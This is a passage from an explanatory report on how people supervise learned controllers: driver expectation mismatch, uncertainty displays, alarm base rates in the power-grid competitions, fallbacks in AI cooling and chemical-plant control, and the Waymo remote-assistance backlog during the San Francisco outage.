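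The researchers tested updates in the Marvin game. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, the update introduced no new errors. Marvin might have been wrong about all blue squares before, for example, and only about small blue squares afterwards. These workers earned more than workers whose Marvin was never updated. For another group, the updated Marvin made errors in new places, and these workers earned less than those who had no update. Their results stabilised once they had learned the new boundary, but learning it would take much longer with a controller that rarely fails.

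Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent new errors. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but it was right on only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the first version had got right. Most updates change the data less, so they would probably introduce fewer new errors.

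To reduce such errors, the researchers changed the training objective to

L + λD,

where L is the usual penalty for errors and D is the same penalty counted only on examples that the old version got right. With λ set to 1, an error on one of those examples counts double. The researchers could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could cost much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience, with gains that varied widely between users.

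These experiments used models that make one prediction at a time. For a controller, a developer could run the old and new versions in a simulator from the same starting conditions, list the cases in which only the new version fails, and show operators these cases before installing the update.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still crashed

Operators can also be wrong about limits they have been told about. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. In two of the experiments, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

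Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, report that all 76 drivers had received instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, 16 in writing and 60 in classroom training. The instructions included examples of when they would have to intervene, such as for objects in the lane. The car also reminded drivers to look ahead if they looked away for too long or too often.

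Thirty of the 76 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others and didn't respond any sooner. After the drive, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers.

The drivers had little time to correct a wrong expectation. The obstacle had been briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, but the car in front then hid it until it was about 60 metres away. Braking at 5 metres per second squared from the maximum speed of 70 kilometres per hour takes about 38 metres, so a driver who only braked would have had to start within about 1.1 seconds of seeing it again. Drivers could also steer around the obstacle, but those who waited to see what their own car would do could easily be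 too late to do either.

The drivers were Volvo employees on a closed track with a safety driver in the back seat, so they may have trusted the car more than they would have on a public road. But the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that drivers responded later to hazards when supervising automation than when driving manually.

The drivers who crashed seem to have been influenced more by half an hour of reliable driving than by the instructions. Drivers can also form expectations before their first trip. Slides by NHTSA (2018) list news reports, articles and blogs among the sources of these expectations.

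### Displays of uncertainty

A monitor's score could help by showing operators when to be careful. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do and changes with the situation. Suppose a controller succeeds in 98 per cent of runs by day and 80 per cent at night, with equal numbers of each. An operator who always expects 89 per cent is right on average, but trusts the controller too little by day and too much at night.

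In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a simple drawing of an uncertain face on the instrument panel in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers with the display had a longer time to collision, the time remaining before a crash at the current speeds. They also trusted and accepted the automation more, and were more aware that it could fail.

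*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes a second display, which Helldin and colleagues tested in 2013 and which showed the automation's level of ability as seven bars. Drivers with this display spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without it, but they took over faster.

Kunze and colleagues tested an animated heartbeat with 34 people in a driving simulator. During a 20-minute motorway drive, the participants did a visual search task on a tablet while the fog outside thickened and thinned. One group saw the car's simulated heart rate, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 when visibility fell to about 90 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The automation failed once, and the car asked the driver to take over with 7 seconds left to avoid a collision.

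Drivers who saw the heartbeat display adjusted their trust and their attention to the road better, and took over more safely. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the tablet task. The extra workload matters most at level 3, where the automation's appeal is that the driver can do something else.

The heartbeat display was also probably more accurate than a real one would be. The researchers set the heart rate directly from the simulated visibility, so it always rose when the fog got thicker. A real monitor raises false alarms and misses failures. A driver who had learned to look away whenever the heartbeat was calm, as drivers with the seven bars did, would be less likely to notice a failure the monitor missed.

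More recent results are mixed. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested three ways to keep drivers aware of the road while they did other tasks on a display projected in front of them. According to a summary by Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems, showing uncertainty alone may reduce attention to driving and lead drivers to misjudge the situation (*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs*, 2026). Interrupting the other task made drivers alternate between it and the road. Combining interruptions with the uncertainty display seemed promising because drivers also paused the task more often on their own, but according to the summary, more research is needed on whether this improves takeovers. Wang and colleagues' display of the car's planned path likewise changed drivers' trust more clearly than their takeovers.

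Kunze and colleagues cite four studies from outside driving, in aviation and the military, in which information about uncertainty improved people's performance.

Overall, the evidence supports uncertainty displays when the score is accurate and the driver notices it. There is much less evidence on displays that are sometimes wrong, the kind that operators of learned controllers would get.

### Other ways to teach operators the limits

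A developer can write a summary of where the controller does well and badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which tell users how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. For the warehouse robot, a description might read "drops about three in ten parcels wrapped in black plastic". The operator would not have to discover the problem, and the developer could revise the description with each update. But developers can describe only the failures they have found, and the crashes on the Volvo track suggest that people may not act on a description alone.

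The machine could instead estimate its chance of success before each task, an estimate researchers sometimes call machine self-confidence. If a delivery robot estimated that it had a 60 per cent chance of crossing a snowy car park, its operator could choose another route or stand by to help. The estimate gives the operator more time than an alarm during the task would, but it can't account for surprises on the way. Operators may also misread it. Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people have trouble interpreting probabilities.

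Practice lets operators experience failures that would otherwise be too rare to learn from. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures of a car's automation. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner at these failures than at unpredictable ones. But all of them received the training, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to it.

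*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people worked with AI systems in a combat game. The researchers had designed the systems to fail in specific situations. One system stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a rule were better at deciding when to use the system. They could also prevent the failure, for example by drawing enemies out of that corner.

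Practice with staged failures, like a written summary, can cover only known failures. It could still have helped on the test track, where the developers knew that the car would not avoid an object in its lane. Drivers who had seen the car fail to brake for such an object might have been less likely to wait for it to act.

A more ambitious approach is to make the limits easier to learn. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI system may work better with a human partner than a more capable but complicated one. Bansal and colleagues similarly recommend choosing models with simple, consistent error boundaries, even if they are slightly less accurate.

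Suppose that, without an operator, controller A fails in 2 per cent of runs, with no pattern that an operator can recognise, and controller B fails in 4 per cent, but only in heavy rain. If an operator prevents a quarter of A's failures and nine in ten of B's, failures occur in 1.5 per cent of runs with A and 0.4 per cent with B, although B is worse on its own.

Bansal and colleagues say researchers still need to develop training methods that reliably produce such boundaries. Until then, a developer can impose a simple limit from outside, for example by forbidding operation in heavy rain and adding a monitor to enforce the rule. Like the minimum heights in Garmin's manual, such a rule is easy to remember and can stay the same after retraining, but it prevents some runs that the controller would have completed.

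## Alarms to operators in AI-run grids and industrial plants

Power grids and industrial plants rarely fail, so even a good monitor gives their operators mostly false alarms. Suppose a controller fails in 1 run in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95 per cent of failures but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the runs without one. In 100,000 runs, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 2 per cent of its alarms are real.

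The table shows what happens if one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Monitor catches every failure | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Controller fails a tenth as often | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

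For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the failure rate. Catching more failures hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. A conformal threshold could keep the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, but it would need at least 999 successful runs for calibration and would probably miss more failures.

Checking every alarm may still be worthwhile. If each check takes 10 minutes, the operator spends about nine hours for every real failure found, which is a small amount of time if it prevents a blackout. But someone who has just checked fifty false alarms has good reason to expect another, and may check the next one less carefully.

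### A competition with an attention budget

In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for programs that control a simulated grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains the difficulty. A transmission line overheats if it carries too much power, and when a line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them. Operators can relieve an overload cheaply by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation, but a large grid has too many combinations to search quickly.

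Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe that year's competition, which added alarms and attracted 100 participants. They expected human operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted each program to warn an operator when it had little confidence in its own actions.

The simulated grid was a third of a standard 118-node test grid, and up to 20 per cent of its energy was renewable. Each competing program, or agent, received the state of the whole grid every five simulated minutes. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and change the output of power stations. An automated opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. A line also disconnected automatically if it stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes. Each test scenario lasted a week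 but ended early if any customers lost power, which the competition counted as a blackout.

To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, which stood for the operator's available attention. Each alarm used one unit, and an agent with less than one unit couldn't raise any. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours to raise another.

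Marot and colleagues judged that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes to study a problem and decide what to do. They counted an alarm as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, because they considered later alarms useless and earlier ones too vague. The agent also had to identify which of three areas of the grid the problem was in.

| Result | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
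| Blackout, alarm 35 minutes before, correct area | 100 |
| Blackout, alarm 35 minutes before, wrong area | 67 |
| Blackout, valid alarm earlier or later than 35 minutes | Lower, depending on the timing |
| Blackout, no valid alarm | −200 |

The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the grid's operating cost made up the rest. False alarms didn't reduce the score directly, so only the budget limited them.

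### How well the best agents warned

The two best agents in the competition, xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each failed 8 of the 24 scenarios. xd_silly gave a valid alarm 15 to 45 minutes before the blackout in five of its failures, and SupremaciaChina did so in four. Judging by the published scores, only one of these nine alarms named the correct area.

The agents also raised alarms before the other seven blackouts, but six of the alarms came only 10 minutes ahead and one 75 minutes ahead. Many of the late alarms followed the loss of a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed too quickly for a useful warning.

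xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina responded to overloads more directly. It also had a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, which improved its alarm score by a few points on validation scenarios. It raised 0.78 alarms a day on average, compared with 0.63 for xd_silly, and had less than one unit of budget left 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent.

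This difference mattered in one January scenario. SupremaciaChina used up its budget, sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and received the penalty. xd_silly got through the same difficult evening with four actions. It failed near the end of the week but had enough budget left to send an alarm 20 minutes before it failed.

In two scenarios, both agents' last alarm came at about the right time only by luck, because they then had no budget left to send another. Marot and colleagues think the agents would otherwise have sent at least one more.

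If the daily averages cover all the simulated days, xd_silly raised about 80 alarms, of which about one in 17 gave a valid warning of a blackout, and SupremaciaChina raised about 105, of which about one in 26 did. The other alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, because an agent might have warned of a real danger and then avoided it. These simulated grids had a blackout about every 17 days. Blackouts are much rarer on real grids, so a far smaller share of alarms would come before one.

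### Better alarm rules and a more capable controller

Marot and colleagues also tested whether simple alarm rules would work as well for a capable controller as for a poor one. They used one agent that never acted and another that chose corrective actions by simulating their effects. Each agent failed all 24 month-long test scenarios, so every scenario needed a valid alarm.

The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might disconnect, and raised an alarm if losing it would cause a serious overload elsewhere.

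| Agent | Valid alarms with the first rule | Valid alarms with the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Takes corrective action | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The better rule helped the passive agent much more than the capable one. If nobody corrects an overload, a blackout is likely to follow, so a rule that detects overloads also predicts most of the passive agent's failures. The capable agent could fix many of the overloads that triggered alarms. Those alarms used up its budget, so it sometimes had no alarms left when a real failure approached. Its remaining failures also had more complicated causes, which the rules didn't detect.

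The test is small, and Marot and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms, but it supports the idea that an alarm should depend on what the controller can handle as well as on the state of the grid. xd_silly's alarms did this by checking whether the agent could find a solution. The researchers suggest that learned alarm models may do better than fixed rules, though like other learned failure predictors, they would need enough failures to learn from.

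### What the simulated operator leaves out

No human operators took part in the competition. The attention budget fell by one unit for each alarm, useful or not, but a real operator might pay less attention after several false alarms and more after a correct one. The budget also recovered at the same rate on quiet days and during a crisis.

The simulated operator never acted on an alarm either, so even a valid alarm could not prevent a blackout. The competition therefore can't show how many blackouts a person could have prevented. The 35 minutes are a design choice that Marot and colleagues say future competitions may adjust, but they are similar to the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators spent getting a feel for the process before a shift.

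### Later competitions and AI4REALNET

The competitions took place every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Since the first one, all the solutions have used an activation threshold, so the agent does nothing until a line's load passes a set level. The agents' interventions therefore also depend on a kind of alarm.

The 2023 competition used the full 118-node grid and again tested warnings. Agents had to raise an alert when they might not be able to handle the loss of a line within the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the winning company. This warning is more specific than the one in 2021 because it links a possible event to the agent's ability to cope with it.

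Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the competitions, includes a reward for training agents to give such alerts. The reward has no attention budget but penalizes needless alerts. These are the default values when the opponent disconnects a line.

| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had raised an alert | +2 | −1 |
| Agent had raised no alert | −10 | +1 |

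If the probability of a blackout is p, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, and staying quiet earns −10p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/7, so an agent should raise an alert whenever p is above about 14 per cent. Only 2 per cent of the alarms from the monitor at the start of this section are real, so it would do better under this reward by staying quiet.

The threshold for raising an alert depends on how harmful each error is. Here, a missed warning loses 12 points compared with a correct one, and a needless alert loses 2 points compared with staying quiet, a ratio of 6 to 1. If only 2 per cent of alarms were real, a missed warning would have to be about 50 times as harmful as a needless alert for the alarms to be worthwhile. A missed warning of a large blackout may well be that harmful. But alerts don't affect the reward when the opponent doesn't disconnect a line, although a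 real operator would still have to read them.

Artelys won mainly because of its alerts, which scored 61.1, against 49.0 and 46.6 for the next two competitors. The runner-up did slightly better at operating the grid (61.9 against 61.5) and wasted less renewable energy. The white paper doesn't give the number of correct alerts, so these scores can't show whether an operator would have found the alerts credible.

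A separate part of the competition tested agents on a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. Artelys' score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. That score didn't include alerts, so the test doesn't show whether they would remain accurate on a real grid. Artelys says the most important remaining task is probably developing displays and controls that help operators make decisions. It was already working on a decision-support tool with the Dutch grid operator TenneT.

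The European research project AI4REALNET gives more attention to the people in the control room. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) says the project studies what operators need from a human-AI team, including explanations and good working conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on research about power grids, railways and air traffic control. Work on the simulated grids has also continued with *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control in the AI4RealNet L2RPN Benchmark* (2026), which uses a benchmark based on the earlier competitions.

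### Cooling for data centres and other buildings

Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended how to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google let a later version control the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The AI system estimates its confidence in each action and discards low-confidence actions. It then checks the best remaining action against safety limits set by the data centre's operators. The control system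 at the data centre checks the action again against its own limits before carrying it out.

If Google's AI cooling system violates a safety limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state. Staff can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. The transfer is gradual to prevent sudden changes in the cooling. Google restricted the AI to a narrow range of conditions, giving up some energy savings for safety. Savings still grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later.

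This system is a learned controller, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) because it may be a form of predictive control.

The later paper *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about when such a system hands back control. It describes three-month trials of a similar algorithm at a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, homes and a clinic. The learned controller and the existing rule-based one alternated daily, and the learned one used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

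The controller used ten neural networks to predict the results of up to 100,000 possible actions. To decide whether an action was safe, it added the standard deviation of the networks' predictions to their average. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.3°F on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the total is 44.8°F and the controller may take the action. If the standard deviation is 1°F, the total is 45.3°F and the controller discards the action. The controller therefore stayed further from a limit when its predictions were less certain.

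Control returned automatically to the rules when the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or could find no permitted action. The AI team or Trane, the company that provided the building controls, could also switch the AI off. Someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand, so AI control couldn't resume unnoticed, unlike the guidance bars on Air France Flight 447.

These weren't handovers, because the rules took over. Staff could look for the cause while the building stayed cool.

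Control could return to the rules because of a mistake in the specification or a broken sensor, not only because of difficult operating conditions or a weakness in the neural networks. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings, and these sometimes conflicted so that no action satisfied them all. The team had to work with Trane to correct the list. The researchers also discovered some faulty sensor data only after the system had removed the AI from control.

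### A learned controller in a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional automation couldn't keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

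Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, trained a controller for these valves on a simulator of the plant. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa's method typically takes about 30 learning trials, after which engineers test the controller on past and current plant data.

ENEOS then let the AI recommend valve settings for six months while operators decided whether to enter them, as Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports. Operators could see how the controller behaved before they had to rely on it. When the AI sets the valves itself, fixed rules limit what it can do, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stay active. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control.

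The first long test ran for 35 days, and Yokogawa (2022) announced it as a world first. An ENEOS manager later said that during the test operators never had to take over and the plant made no substandard product. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that operation stayed stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

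In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could switch the AI off. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and staff say they have learned new techniques by watching it.

These calls show that the number of takeovers is an incomplete measure. An operator may doubt the controller but leave it running because a colleague advises it or because a test is under way. Here, the operators' doubts seem to have come from unfamiliar behaviour rather than a failure, but if the controller had been wrong, their hesitation could have used up time needed to recover.

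Returning to conventional control is also harder at Yokkaichi than in the cooling trials, where rules could run the equipment. Conventional automation couldn't manage the Yokkaichi valves, so unless ENEOS has since added another backup, someone has to adjust them by hand again when the AI is stopped. Operators used to do this about 96 times a day and now get much less practice, which is how Bainbridge warned that operators lose their skills.

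### How often control returned to people

These accounts describe the ways to stop the AI in much more detail than how often anyone used them.

| Deployment | What the accounts report | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Safety checks, automatic fallback and the right of staff to exit | Number and causes of exits |
| Two commercial cooling systems | Conditions for returning to the rules, with some examples of causes | Number of returns, and how long each lasted |
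| ENEOS distillation column | No manual takeover in the first 35 days; no model-related problems in more than four years | Number of times operators stopped the AI after the first 35 days |

The record of 35 days without a takeover is encouraging but short. If takeovers happen at random at a constant rate, it rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every 12 days. Four years without a takeover would be much stronger evidence, but "no model-related problems" doesn't mean there were no takeovers. An operator might have stopped the AI because of a broken sensor or planned maintenance, which the company might not count as a problem with the model.

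The four years may also cover more than one version of the controller. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that an improved version went into service in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both can be true, but a clean record across several versions is weaker evidence about any one of them.

Nearly all of this information comes from companies that developed or use the systems, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The energy savings are easier to check in the cooling trials, where Luo, Paduraru and colleagues compared the AI with a rule-based controller on alternate days under similar weather and demand. They left out the two hours after each daily change of controller so that one controller's effects wouldn't distort the other's results, but those hours would have shown how smoothly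 control changed over.

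## When many controllers ask for help at once

A company can install one trained controller in thousands of machines and have a small remote team help any that get stuck. This works only if few machines get stuck at the same time.

### Why copies reach their limits together

Copies of a single network give the same output for the same input, a gap in the training data affects all of them, and an update can change the whole fleet's limits at once. Separately trained networks, by contrast, can fail in different situations even if they learned from the same data. Human drivers also differ in experience and caution, so a confusing junction stops only some of them.

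When one event, such as a power cut or a flood, changes conditions for every machine in an area, a shared weakness can make them all ask for help at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help in 1 per cent of minutes. If they ask independently, the remote team gets 8 requests a minute on average, and more than 20 in only about one minute a week. If all the cars ask in the same 1 per cent of minutes, the average is still 8, but the team gets 800 requests in each of those minutes and none in the rest.

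Stuck machines can also block others. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the local firefighters' union describes robotaxis travelling in a long line. If the first one meets a situation it can't handle, those behind it stop too, and together they block the road.

Copies of a controller can also make the same mistake without asking for help. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, partly because three of its cars had driven into the same construction closure (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A larger remote team can't prevent such failures if it only answers requests.

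### The San Francisco outage

Waymo's driverless robotaxis can request advice from a remote assistant in ambiguous situations. The car doesn't have to follow the advice, and it continues to steer and brake itself, so this isn't a full handover. But a car that waits for an answer still depends on an assistant being free.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting delays added to congestion.

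The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 noon | Some traffic lights are out. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours. |
| 2:20 pm | The first firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
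| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| After 5:14 pm | A disabled Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly reports 1,593 stalled cars in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the congestion came from unanswered requests.

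The city's emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had trouble answering both its own cars and the dispatchers, who could tell it which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The 7,000 crossings support him, because they show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But the software also determined when the cars asked for confirmation and made them wait for the answer. Waymo says it introduced these checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and the limit it reached was how many requests its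 staff could answer at once.

A failed data link could have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention the network.

### How long a queue takes to clear

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says Waymo "employs" 70, but covering every shift must take more people. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer may be free for routine questions. Waymo hasn't said how many were on duty during the outage.

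How often cars ask for help is also unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose this. The table therefore uses assumed numbers, with 500 requests arriving at once and 70 assistants who each handle one at a time.

| Time per request | Average time until a car has its answer | 490 requests answered | All 500 answered |
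|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 min | 3.5 min | 4 min |
| 3 minutes | 12 min | 21 min | 24 min |

In San Francisco the requests built up over hours, and a steady stream can be worse than a single burst. Suppose 30 requests arrive every minute. If each takes 2 minutes, 70 assistants can answer 35 a minute and keep up. If each takes 3 minutes, they can answer only about 23, so the queue grows by nearly 7 a minute. After an hour it reaches 400, and a new request has to wait about 17 minutes. A small increase in the time per request might explain why Waymo's cars coped for several hours before answers slowed down, though Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to check.

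At the hearing, a city supervisor objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference during the outage. Signals take about a tenth of a second longer to reach assistants abroad than those in the United States. That delay hardly matters when a car waits for minutes, but local knowledge might matter more.

### Ways to shorten the queue

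The most direct solution is to employ enough assistants for the busiest hour. Answering 500 three-minute requests within three minutes would take 500 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. On-call staff cost less but start work only after a queue has formed. A single worldwide team can concentrate on one city in an emergency, but then cars in other cities also wait longer. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for a federal requirement for backup remote staff. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

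Waymo has also set up a triage system that ranks problems by priority. In the example with three-minute requests, if 50 of the 500 cars are blocking emergency routes and the assistants answer those first, all 50 have an answer after 3 minutes instead of an average of 12. The other 450 wait only about a minute longer. Identifying those 50 is difficult because a stopped car may not detect that an ambulance three streets away needs to get past. Dispatchers know this, but they can pass it on only if somebody answers their calls.

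Waymo's main change was to let its cars proceed with fewer confirmations. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they make fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert so that staff can respond sooner. In the example with 30 requests a minute, halving the number of requests would end the backlog even if each one took 3 minutes.

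The drawback is that nobody checks a doubtful decision. If 1,000 cars would have asked and 0.5 per cent of them were about to do something unsafe, five unsafe decisions now go ahead. A mistake in the regional marking could also mislead every car in the area at once. But human assistants make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Assistants who hurry to clear a queue may well make more such mistakes.

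A car can also leave the traffic lane before it stops, so that a slow answer does less harm. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. According to Futurism, Waymo says its cars move out of the lane when "appropriate and able". However, a car waiting at a dark junction may have to cross it to reach a free space, and that is the manoeuvre it needs help with. The car therefore has to decide whether to pull over early, while there is still somewhere to stop, and it will sometimes pull over when an answer would have come within seconds. Hundreds of cars may also need more kerb space than a crowded street has.

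### Regulation and the stoppages of 2026

At a CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo claimed that its data on stoppages were confidential, but it published the main figures three weeks later. San Francisco's agencies then asked the state to require emergency plans that companies test with the city and expand as their fleets grow. A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency services can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This rule should shorten the dispatchers' wait, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars. The DMV adopted rules on 28 April that let it restrict part of a company's service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and the freeway ban followed in November.

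Mass stoppages continued in 2026, though the reports don't attribute them to a backlog of requests for help. On 31 March, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the police blamed a "system failure". China then suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

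On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. More than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours, which shows that leaving the road doesn't always solve the problem. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some cars idled until their batteries ran out. A stopped car therefore needs enough charge to last until its turn for help.

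By the time Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in heavy rain on November 18, at least two of its cars had blocked flooded streets in San Francisco (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). On November 23 it instead stopped at 4 am, because storms were forecast (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Stopping in advance prevents a queue of help requests, but passengers lose the service in bad weather. It also requires a forecast, and there is none for a substation fire.

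### Grids, plants and data centres

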